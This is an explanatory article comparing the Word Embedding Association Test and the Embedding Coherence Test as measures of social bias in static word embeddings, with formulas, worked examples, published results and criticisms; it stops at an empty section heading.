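# Comparing the Word Embedding Association Test and the Embedding Coherence Test as measures of social bias in word embeddings

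## What the two tests are meant to detect

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and the Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) score social bias in word embeddings, the tables of numbers that many language-processing programs use to represent words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT, and *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (Dev and Phillips, 2019) introduced ECT. Each test takes an embedding and a few short word lists and returns one number. WEAT scores run from -2 to 2, with 0 meaning no bias, while ECT scores run from -1 to 1, with 1 meaning no bias.

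### Word embeddings

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, a list of numbers (often 300) that places the word at a point in a space. A program learns these numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs, without being given a definition. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for bias tests, gives the example of "dog" and "cat", which occur in similar sentences and so get similar vectors.

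Three methods produce most of the embeddings in the bias literature:

- **word2vec**, from Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trains a small model to guess a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and keeps the vectors that make the guesses good.
- **GloVe**, from Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, first counts how often every pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus, then fits the vectors to the logarithms of those counts.
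- **fastText**, which grew out of Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for the word and its fragments of three to six characters, so that even a word missing from the training text gets a vector.

An example from Pennington and colleagues shows how word counts capture meaning. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085, and it was close to 1 for "water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither. Similarly, if people write about nurses mostly as women, "nurse" will be more likely to occur near "she" than near "he". The vectors will reflect that difference too, because the method can't distinguish a stereotype from a fact of physics.

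An embedding with one vector per word uses the same vector for all of a word's senses. The name "Will" shares its vector with the verb, which complicates any test that uses first names to represent groups. Newer models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so researchers call the older embeddings "static."

### Cosine similarity

Both tests measure how closely two words are associated by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

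$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the cosine is 1 because the vectors differ only in length, not direction. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of -1.

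A high cosine similarity between two words means, roughly, that people use them in similar contexts, but what counts as high depends on the embedding. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) note that cosine similarity is a fair measure of association only when the vectors spread about evenly in all directions, and in real embeddings they often don't. An even spread would put the average similarity in a random sample of 2,000 vectors near 0, but it was 0.192 for a GloVe embedding and 0.997 for GPT-2. A similarity of 0.2 between "she" and "nurse" therefore means almost nothing on its own. It has to be compared with another similarity, such as that between "he" and "nurse", and both tests consist of such comparisons.

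### The notion of bias the tests share

*Bias Silhouette Analysis* (2021), which audits bias metrics including WEAT and ECT, traces both tests to the intuition that an embedding is biased when it associates a social group with a concept more strongly than it should. In practice, this means more strongly than it associates another group with that concept.

Both tests need words for groups and words for concepts. Group words stand for a social group, such as "he", "she", or first names common in one community. Concept words stand for an occupation, trait or judgement that may be tied to a group, such as "nurse" or "pleasant". The literature has no settled names for these two kinds of words. In the WEFE library, "target" always means group words and "attribute" always means concept words. The original WEAT paper uses these labels less consistently. In its race test, the target sets hold names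 and the attribute sets hold pleasant and unpleasant words, but in its test of gender and mathematics, the target sets hold concept words ("algebra", "poetry") and the attribute sets hold gendered words. Anyone copying word lists from a paper into a program has to check which sets hold the group words.

An association of this kind need not be a prejudice, or even false. In the 2016 preprint of the WEAT paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan compared how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with female terms with the percentage of women among US workers in each occupation in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. Much of what a gender test detects in occupation words is therefore a fairly accurate record of who does which jobs. They reserve the word "prejudice" for harmful biases, and hold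 that only the consequences distinguish these from other biases. Neither test can make that distinction, because neither measures consequences.

### WEAT and the Implicit Association Test

WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a psychological experiment that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when the task pairs flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists take the faster response as a sign that the two ideas are linked in the person's mind, and have used the test to study attitudes to race and gender that people may not admit to or may not know they have.

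Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, on the assumption that words people pair faster should lie closer together in the embedding. They represented each category with a set of words, because a single word has too many meanings to give a stable measurement. The sets came from the psychologists' own experiments, minus some names that were too rare in the corpus. For the embedding, they used a ready-made GloVe model trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text.

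Every result reported by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues is in the same direction as the human result. An effect size here is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Categories compared | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in GloVe (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, with pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, with pleasant and unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
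| European American and African American names, with pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male and female names, with career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts, with male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts, with male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The WEAT paper warns against comparing the magnitudes of IAT and WEAT effect sizes. An IAT effect size depends on variation among people, while a WEAT effect size depends on variation among words. The embedding blends the writing of everyone in the corpus, so it has no individual subjects to vary. The table therefore doesn't show that the embedding is more than twice as sexist about careers as the 38,797 people who took that IAT. Although the two columns share a name and a rough scale, only the direction of the effects can be compared.

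The analogy with the IAT is also imperfect because the IAT is meant to measure implicit associations, while a web corpus includes prejudices that people state outright. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) therefore argues that a WEAT score mixes explicit and implicit bias and measures neither correctly. This matters a good deal to a social scientist who wants to use the score as a proxy for unconscious attitudes, but hardly at all to someone auditing an embedding, since a program will pick up both kinds of bias.

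The original WEAT paper aimed to show that ordinary text carries recoverable traces of human associations, both harmless and harmful. It reported finding every bias from the psychological literature that it tested for. This is strong support for the paper's thesis but weaker support for WEAT as a general-purpose detector, because every word list came from a case where people were already known to show the effect, and a detector must also avoid reporting bias where there is none.

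### ECT and the problem of checking a repair

Dev and Phillips needed a way to tell whether their debiasing had worked. Debiasing means changing an embedding or its training text so that measured bias falls. Their main method first finds a bias direction, a vector that represents a group difference such as the one between female and male words. It then removes the part of every word's vector that lies along that direction.

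In the best-known earlier attempt, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016 had crowdworkers judge whether an embedding's analogies were biased. An embedding can complete analogies by vector arithmetic. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", for example, the GloVe embedding that Dev and Phillips used returned "nurse". Dev and Phillips wanted to avoid crowdsourcing, so they proposed two automatic checks: the Embedding Quality Test, which scores analogies against a dictionary of synonyms, and ECT.

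ECT is based on the idea that in an embedding free of gender bias, male and female words should have the same professions as near neighbours, in the same order. For example, Dev and Phillips say that if "doctor" is the second closest profession to both "man" and "woman", the bias in that word has been dampened. They chose to compare order rather than exact distance because the distance between "man" and "doctor" depends on every use of "man", including talk of humankind and exclamations like "oh man", and much of that has nothing to do with how people see doctors. Comparing order is less strict than requiring equal distances, which would penalise an embedding for those extra senses.

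ECT began as a way to compare an embedding before and after debiasing, with a rise in the score towards 1 as the intended result. The paper that introduced it also reported WEAT results for the same embeddings, and the two tests have appeared together in debiasing papers since.

### The two questions in plain words

To test whether an embedding associates work with men, someone using WEAT would need four lists, such as career words, family words, male names and female names. WEAT measures whether career words are, on average, closer to the male names relative to the female names than family words are. A positive score means that the association runs in the direction set by how the tester arranged the lists, so swapping the male and female names flips the sign.

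To check for gender bias with the Embedding Coherence Test, a tester needs three lists: male words, female words and professions. The test averages the male words into one vector and the female words into another, ranks the professions by closeness to each, and scores how well the two rankings agree. If "nurse" is near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of the other, the score drops. Swapping the male and female words doesn't change the score, so a tester can tell from a low score that the groups differ, but has to look at the rankings to see which professions are closer to which group.

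WEAT is suited to testing whether word embeddings contain a specific stereotype. ECT does not require a stereotype to be specified in advance, only a list of words that should relate to both groups in the same way.

### An embedding is not an application

Both tests use only the word vectors themselves. Researchers call this intrinsic evaluation, whereas extrinsic evaluation examines the output of a system that uses the vectors. Bias in the vectors could plausibly affect that output. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine a crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how close each word lies to positive and negative terms. In GloVe, European American names lie closer to pleasant words than African American names do, so the names of the cast would affect a review's score.

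The WEAT paper calls this program a straw man. A real system might learn to ignore names or might make things worse, and no test of the embedding can settle which. The same caution applies to the paper's most striking example, which uses names from a field experiment where identical résumés drew 50% more interview offers under European American names. The WEAT effect size for those names with pleasant and unpleasant words was 1.50. Because the embedding had not been used to screen résumés, connecting the two findings required assuming that closeness to "pleasant" corresponds to an invitation to interview. *POLAR* (2026), which adapts association tests to vectors for individual social-media users, repeats a concern from earlier work that intrinsic scores can be unstable or only loosely connected to harms in use.

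### Who still uses static embeddings and these tests

Large language models have replaced word2vec and GloVe for most tasks, but people still use the older embeddings. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) released new English vectors from Stanford, partly because the 2014 set lacked words like "covid". They think such embeddings are still useful where data or computing power is scarce and where researchers want a model they can interpret. The WEFE library, which implements both WEAT and ECT, had been downloaded more than 42,000 times by 2025. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also used WEAT as one of its measures in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

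Much of the current demand for WEAT comes from outside engineering. Ono and colleagues list studies that apply it and its variants to clinical notes, legal opinions, court proceedings and two centuries of stereotypes about social groups. In historical work of this kind, researchers often don't plan to use the embedding in an application. They use it to measure the bias in a body of text.

Fewer people use ECT than WEAT, mostly those who work on debiasing, and the name doesn't always refer to the same comparison. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation*, use it on word2vec, GloVe and Numberbatch to check that debiasing has left the neighbourhoods of words intact. They compare rankings before and after debiasing, whereas Dev and Phillips compared rankings for two groups. In their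 version, a score near 1 means that little has changed, so any amount of bias could remain.

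## Computing the Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, which must be the same size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. It scores each target word by how much more similar it is to A than to B, compares the scores of X with those of Y, and standardises the difference. It then tests how likely a difference this large would be if the target words were sorted into X and Y at random.

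The example below uses made-up similarities and can be worked by hand. The target sets hold concept words, X = {engineer, captain} and Y = {nurse, dancer}. The attribute sets hold group words, A = {he} and B = {she}.

| Target word | Set | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| captain | X | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| nurse | Y | 0.35 | 0.55 | -0.20 |
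| dancer | Y | 0.30 | 0.60 | -0.30 |

### The association of one word and the test statistic

The last column is the association of a single word w with the attribute sets:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

For "engineer" this is 0.60 - 0.30 = 0.30, so the word leans towards "he". If A contained eight male terms, the first number would be the average of their eight similarities to "engineer".

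The test statistic, S, adds up the associations in X and subtracts those in Y. With s(w) as shorthand for s(w,A,B), the formula is

$$S = \sum_{w \in X} s(w) - \sum_{w \in Y} s(w)$$

Here the test statistic is (0.30 + 0.20) - (-0.20 - 0.30) = 1.00. A positive value means that X leans towards A and Y towards B.

Because the original formula uses sums, the statistic grows with the size of the target sets. Some papers, including *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), use means instead, which would give 0.50 for the same words. The choice doesn't affect the p-value, but raw test statistics from two papers may not be on the same scale.

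*Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, a page in the documentation of the Python auditing library Responsibly, also derives a geometric interpretation of the statistic. If every vector has length 1, the test statistic is the inner product of two directions, divided by the number of words in each attribute set. The first direction is the sum of the vectors in X minus the sum of those in Y, and the second is the same difference for A and B. In the example, the statistic measures how far the direction from "nurse" and "dancer" to "engineer" and "captain" lines up with the direction from "she" to "he".

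### The effect size

The effect size d divides the difference between the two mean associations by the standard deviation of the associations of all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

The numerator is 0.25 - (-0.25) = 0.50. For the denominator, the four associations average 0 and their squares add up to 0.26. Dividing that sum by 4 and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of 0.255 and d = 1.96. Dividing by 3 instead gives a sample standard deviation of 0.294 and d = 1.70.

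Caliskan and colleagues write only "std-dev" in their formula, which could mean the population or the sample standard deviation, so both values are defensible. The usual range of -2 to 2 applies to the population version. With the sample version, the maximum is 2√((n-1)/n), where n is the total number of target words, or 1.73 for four words and 1.94 for sixteen. The two results in the example are therefore equally close to their respective maximums. The choice of version hardly matters with 25 words in each set, but with very short lists it can change the result enough to look like a difference in bias.

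The effect size d also depends on which pair of sets holds the group words. Suppose the tester swaps the pairs, so that X = {he}, Y = {she}, A = {engineer, captain} and B = {nurse, dancer}. The eight similarities are the same and the numerator is still 0.50, but the standard deviation now covers only two associations, 0.25 for "he" and -0.25 for "she". The standard deviation falls to 0.25, so d rises from 1.96 to 2.00.

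### The permutation test

*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out that a large d may be an accident of how the vectors lie in the space. The permutation test is meant to guard against this. Its null hypothesis is that X and Y don't differ in their relative similarity to A and B. If this were true, the labels X and Y would be arbitrary, and randomly splitting the same words into two equal sets would often give a statistic as large as the observed one.

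The tester pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way and recalculates the test statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits whose statistic is at least as large as the original. Four words allow only six splits:

| Words placed in X | Words placed in Y | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| engineer, captain | nurse, dancer | 1.00 |
| engineer, nurse | captain, dancer | 0.20 |
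| engineer, dancer | captain, nurse | 0.00 |
| captain, nurse | engineer, dancer | 0.00 |
| captain, dancer | engineer, nurse | -0.20 |
| nurse, dancer | engineer, captain | -1.00 |

Only the original split reaches 1.00, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p possible with two words per set, because the original split always counts as one of the six. The result is therefore not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the effect size is 1.96 out of a maximum of 2. Three words per set allow 20 splits and a minimum p of exactly 0.05. Four allow 70 splits and a minimum of 0.014, so each set needs at least four words for p to fall below the threshold.

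Caliskan and colleagues describe the p-value in prose as the probability of the "observed (or greater)" difference, but their formula counts only splits with a strictly greater statistic. The prose definition is more sensible, because the formula gives the example a p-value of 0/6 = 0, and four words cannot provide evidence that strong.

Checking every equal split is impractical when the word lists are long. Two sets of eight words have 12,870 equal splits, which a computer can check quickly, but two sets of 25 have about 126 trillion, so testers use a random sample. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), for example, used 100,000 random splits. With a sample of that size, the smallest nonzero p-value is 0.00001, so a reported value of 0 means only that no sampled split gave a more extreme result.

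The test is also one-sided, so if the association runs opposite to the way the tester arranged the lists, d is negative and p is large, even if the association is strong.

### The results of 2017

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion tokens, then repeated them on a word2vec embedding trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. They rounded the p-values up.

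| Target sets X and Y | Attribute sets A and B | Words per target set (GloVe) | d and p in GloVe | d and p in word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 (10⁻⁷) | 1.54 (10⁻⁷) |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 (10⁻⁷) | 1.63 (10⁻⁸) |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 (10⁻⁸) | 0.58 (10⁻²) |
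| The same groups, names from the résumé experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 | 1.50 (10⁻⁴) | 1.24 (10⁻³) |
| The same résumé names | Shorter pleasant and unpleasant lists | 16 | 1.28 (10⁻³) | 0.72 (10⁻²) |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 (10⁻³) | 1.89 (10⁻⁴) |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.06 (0.018) | 0.97 (0.027) |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.24 (10⁻²) | 1.24 (10⁻²) |
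| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 1.38 (10⁻²) | 1.30 (0.012) |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 (10⁻²) | -0.08 (0.57) |

The gender results are consistent across the two embeddings, and the career and family test gives the largest effect size in both. The results for names are less consistent. The effect size in the first race test drops from 1.41 to 0.58, and the age effect disappears. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare and their vectors therefore noisy. That is plausible, but the two embeddings also differ in algorithm and in the kind of text they were trained on, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

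Two rows use the same résumé names and differ only in the pleasant and unpleasant words, with 25 of each in one row and 8 of each in the other. With the shorter lists, d falls from 1.50 to 1.28 in GloVe and from 1.24 to 0.72 in word2vec, which suggests that the test is sensitive to its word lists.

The paper calls every word2vec effect large except the one for age. But effects of 0.58 and 0.72 are medium by the conventional thresholds for Cohen's d that it quotes (0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium, 0.8 for large). Those thresholds don't fit WEAT well, because its denominator differs from the one in Cohen's d.

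### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Cohen's d usually divides the gap between two groups by the spread within them and has no upper limit. WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words together, which includes the gap itself, so the denominator grows as the gap widens and d levels off at 2. In the four-word example, the spread within each set is only 0.05, so dividing by that would give 0.50/0.05 = 10 instead of 1.96. The top of the WEAT scale is therefore heavily compressed. For equal target sets and population standard deviations, a WEAT score of 1.50 corresponds to a within-group d of about 2.3, and 1.81 to about 4.3.

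Dividing by the standard deviation also removes all information about the absolute size of the gap. If every association in the example were 100 times smaller, "engineer" would score 0.003 and "dancer" -0.003. The gap between the means would fall from 0.50 to 0.005, the standard deviation would fall in the same proportion, and d would still be 1.96. The size of the gap appears only in the numerator, which papers often leave out.

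The effect size d measures how cleanly the two sets separate into tight clusters with a gap between them. If every X word scored 0.31 and every Y word 0.30, d would be exactly 2. Scatter within the sets lowers d, even when the sets don't overlap. For example, suppose each set has eight words, and one X word has a strong association with A while the other seven score only slightly above the Y words. Every X word still outranks every Y word, so the permutation test returns its smallest possible p-value, 1/12,870. But d is only about 0.52, because the outlier accounts for nearly all the spread.

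d also does not reflect a lean that all the target words share. Adding 0.40 to each association in the example would put all four occupations closer to "he" than to "she", with "dancer" at 0.10 and "engineer" at 0.70, but the differences between them, and therefore d, would not change. This also happens in real embeddings. In the GloVe test of age, the young and the old names both lie closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and d is 1.21 because this lean is stronger for the young names. The embedding therefore does not associate old names with unpleasantness, but a reader can see this only from the single-word associations.

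### Proofs about the scale and the zero point

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, turned observations of this kind into theorems. They set two requirements for a bias score. It is "magnitude-comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute sets, so a given score is equally close to the maximum in any embedding. It is "unbiased-trustworthy" if it takes its no-bias value exactly when every target word is equally similar to all the groups. Under their definition, one biased word makes the whole set biased, even if another word's opposite bias cancels it out.

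The association s of a single word meets the second requirement but not the first. By definition, it is 0 exactly when the word's average similarities to A and B are equal. Its maximum, however, depends on A and B. Schröder and colleagues show that s can be no larger than the distance between the average vectors of A and B, once every attribute word's vector is scaled to length 1. If A contains only "he" and B only "she", that distance is √(2 - 2cos(he, she)). The maximum is then 0.77 in an embedding where the two words have a similarity of 0.70, and 0.45 in one where they have a similarity of 0.90. An association of 0.30 is 39% of the maximum in the first embedding and 67% in the second.

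They also used 25 pairs of gender terms to measure this distance in ten language models, and reported values from 0.198 for DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 for XLNet. The XLNet value can't be the quantity in the theorem, because two averages of unit vectors are at most 2 apart. It probably comes from vectors that were not scaled to unit length. The other nine values are all below 2, but the largest is still more than five times the smallest.

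The effect size d, by contrast, is magnitude-comparable. With m words in each target set, d equals 2/m times the sum of the standardised associations of the words in X, where standardising means subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the overall standard deviation. By a lemma, any m of the 2m standardised values sum to between -m and m, so d lies between -2 and 2. It reaches these limits when all the words in X have one association value and all the words in Y have another, and such target vectors exist for any A and B whose averaged vectors differ. Magnitude-comparability guarantees only that two tests have the same limits. A d of 1.5 may still represent different amounts of bias in different embeddings.

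The counterexample to trustworthiness uses four target words. The first word in X has the same association as the first word in Y, and the second word in X has the same association as the second word in Y, so the two means are equal and d = 0, whatever the associations are. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this with "engineer" in X and "secretary" in Y, both leaning equally towards the same gender. If both score 0.20 and the second word in each set scores 0, the embedding is biased by Schröder and colleagues' definition, but WEAT returns the value for no bias.

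The four words from the worked example can produce the same failure if the tester sorts them differently. With X = {engineer, dancer} and Y = {captain, nurse}, both means are 0 and d is 0, although the words are as gendered as they were when d was 1.96. WEAT can detect the stereotype that the tester built into the lists, but it misses others that cut across them.

The formula also fails for a perfectly fair embedding, the case that d = 0 is supposed to describe. If every target word had an association of 0, the standard deviation would be 0 as well, and d would be 0/0, which is undefined. In practice, associations are never exactly equal, so a program will return some number, but when all of them are tiny, that number depends on tiny differences between them.

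Schröder and colleagues looked for these effects in job titles that are stereotypically male or female. In DistilBERT, a smaller selection of titles gave two clearly distinct groups of associations, while a larger selection gave groups that were almost separable. The effect size, d, was lower for the smaller selection, even though most people would call that selection more biased. In GPT, the two groups had similar associations and d was low, as it should be. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT is useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for quantifying it, and that authors should always report the p-value with d. They also conclude that a low score is not evidence that an embedding is fair.

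Their 2021 preprint proposes a replacement called SAME. It divides each word's association by its maximum possible value and averages the absolute values of the results, so words can't cancel out and don't need to be sorted into X and Y. If "he" and "she" have a similarity of 0.70, the four example words get a SAME score of 0.32 in any arrangement. According to their proofs, SAME meets both requirements. However, it doesn't show which way each word leans unless the tester also looks at the signed values.

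### The argument that WEAT overestimates bias

In an older and more widely cited criticism, *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue that WEAT "systematically overestimates bias". One of their arguments is about word frequency and the other is about very short lists.

The first applies to GloVe and to skip-gram with negative sampling, a common form of word2vec. Both methods produce vectors whose inner products approximate statistics on how often words occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore call a word unbiased between "he" and "she" if it is equally associated with both in the training text. Such a word would have the same inner product with "he" as with "she" if the inner products matched the statistics exactly and the vectors met some further geometric assumptions.

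WEAT uses cosines rather than inner products. A cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, and the length of a word's vector depends on how frequent the word is. Suppose the vector for "he" has length 4, the vector for "she" has length 5, and a neutral word of length 3 has an inner product of 6 with each. Its cosines are 6/12 = 0.50 with "he" and 6/15 = 0.40 with "she". The difference, s, is 0.10, so the word seems to lean male. The two cosines agree only if "he" and "she" are equally frequent, a condition that the WEAT paper doesn't state.

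That small error can distort d more than its size suggests. With these lengths, the association of any neutral word is one fifth of its similarity to "he". If every target word were neutral, d would measure whether the X words are closer than the Y words to gendered words in general. Since d does not depend on scale, a slight difference in frequency could produce as large an effect size as a big one. Real target words are rarely so neutral, and their actual associations will usually be much larger than the error. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. They expect frequencies to be less balanced in vaguer sets, such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

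This argument shows that WEAT can find bias where the co-occurrence statistics have none, but the error can also go the other way. If the lengths stay the same but the word has an inner product of 6 with "he" and 7.5 with "she", the training text ties it more closely to "she", yet both cosines are 0.50 and s is 0. Because a difference in frequency can hide a bias as well as create one, "overestimates" is too strong a summary. Later work has repeated it, however. For example, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* cites it as a reason to take WEAT results "with a grain of salt".

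The second argument is that if X and Y hold one word each, d is always 2 or -2. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so dividing their difference by it gives 2 or -2, however small the difference is. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to get whichever result they want by choosing the attribute words. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man", with d = 2 in both cases. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", the test statistic is only 0.001, but d is still 2.

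They describe these results as highly significant, with p = 0.0, and present others with d = -2 and p = 0.5 as inconclusive. Neither p-value is very informative, because two words allow only two splits. The published formula counts only splits whose statistic is strictly greater than that of the original split, so it gives 0/2 when the original has the larger statistic and 1/2 when it has the smaller. The original split should also be counted, which changes the values to 1/2 and 1, so a correctly run permutation test would have found none of the contrived results significant.

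Caliskan and colleagues had already stated in their 2016 draft that WEAT, unlike the IAT, can only compare sets of target concepts, so using it with one word per set is a misuse. But the lemma of Schröder and colleagues shows that the same problem can occur with sets of any length, because d reaches 2 whenever the associations within each set are identical, however small the gap between the sets.

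### RIPA and the replies to it

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose to replace WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA). It starts from pairs of group words, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"), and subtracts one vector from the other in each pair. The first principal component of these differences, which is the single direction that captures most of their variation, becomes the bias direction b, scaled to length 1. The RIPA of a word is its inner product with that direction:

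$$\beta(w;b) = w \cdot b$$

With a single pair, b is the difference between the two vectors, scaled to unit length. The neutral word above, which had equal inner products with "he" and "she", correctly gets a RIPA of 0. Under the same assumption of perfect reproduction, the RIPA of a word w in a skip-gram embedding is proportional to log[p(w|x)/p(w|y)], which compares how likely w is to occur near x and near y, the two words of the pair. The choice of pair should also matter little if the pairs have roughly the same difference vector.

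Because this formula links the score to the training text, it allows researchers to compare how gendered a word is in the embedding with how gendered it was in the text, which WEAT doesn't. Ethayarajh and colleagues made that comparison for skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was practically the same in the text (0.125) and the embedding (0.119). For 68 stereotyped words, it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The score for "nurse" went from -0.190 to -1.047, where negative means female. The embedding therefore amplified existing stereotypes without making the vocabulary as a whole more gendered.

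RIPA deliberately has no p-value, because whether an association is spurious depends on how often the words occurred together in the corpus, which can't be determined from the vectors alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues call WEAT's notion of significance "disingenuous" for this reason. The objection is fair if a reader takes p as the probability that the association in the text arose by chance. But the permutation test only tests whether the sorting into X and Y is better than a random one, which doesn't require the corpus.

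In their 2021 preprint, Schröder and colleagues reply to the case for inner products. They argue that the definition of bias behind RIPA concerns co-occurrence in the training text, and that it is unclear how much the extra information in vector length affects fairness in use. Some applications, such as document clustering, compare words or texts by cosine, so a cosine-based score is the relevant measure there. They add that RIPA covers only single words. In an average over a set, words with long vectors would count for more, and dividing by length to prevent this leads back to a cosine. The disagreement is partly about the score's purpose, since RIPA is suited to tracing an association back to the text and cosines to evaluating embeddings for a program that uses cosines.

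RIPA is also harder to apply. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) reports RIPA scores for individual words but not for indirect stereotypes, partly because the method needs group words that come in pairs, such as "he" and "she". A first name common in one community has no particular counterpart in another. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes RIPA as more theoretically robust but uses WEAT in its experiments, because WEAT was the most widely used measure and nobody had yet extended RIPA to enough languages and types of bias.

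## Computing the Embedding Coherence Test

The ECT score is the Spearman correlation between two rankings of the same concept words, usually professions, with one ranking for each group.

### The procedure

Dev and Phillips took their group words from pairs such as ("man", "woman") and ("he", "she"). Their ranked words were a list of nearly 300 professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues. The calculation has four steps:

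1. Average the vectors of the male words into one mean vector, m, and those of the female words into another, f.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every profession with m, then with f.
3. In each of the two lists of similarities, replace the values by their ranks.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of ranks.

If no two values in a list are equal, the last step reduces to a short formula, given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman coefficient of rank correlation*:

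$$\text{ECT} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Here k is the number of ranked words, and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of word i. Exact ties between cosines are rare, and statistical software handles them. A Spearman function ranks its inputs, so a program can skip step 3 and pass it the raw cosines.

The group words came in pairs, but the pairing has no effect because an average doesn't depend on the order of its items. Dev and Phillips also ran a version with ten male and ten female first names, which don't form natural pairs.

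For the four words of the WEAT example, each averaged set contains one word, "he" or "she", so the mean is simply that word's vector. Ranking the similarities from highest to lowest gives:

| Ranked word | Rank by "he" | Rank by "she" | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 1 | 4 | -3 | 9 |
| captain | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| nurse | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| dancer | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so ECT = 1 - (6 × 20)/(4 × 15) = -1. This is the lowest possible score, because the two orders are exact reverses.

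### Averaging before comparing

WEAT computes a cosine with each group word and then averages the cosines. ECT averages the vectors first, which gives longer vectors more weight. Writing out the cosine of a profession p with the mean of the male words a shows this:

$$\cos(p,m) = \frac{1}{|M|\,\|m\|}\sum_{a \in M} \|a\|\cos(p,a)$$

The fraction in front of the sum is the same for every profession, so it can't change their order. ECT therefore ranks the professions by their average cosine with the male words, weighted by the length of each male word's vector. If the tester first scales all vectors to length 1, the weights are equal, and ECT ranks the professions by the same average cosines that WEAT subtracts from each other.

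An example in the WEFE documentation shows that the weighting can matter. It uses eight female words, eight male words and eight ranked words about family life, such as "home" and "wedding". Scaling the vectors to length 1 lowers the sum of squared rank differences from 32 to 20, which raises the score from 0.619 to 0.762. The cosines do not depend on the lengths of the ranked words' vectors, so the whole difference comes from the weights of the group words.

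### Order instead of distance

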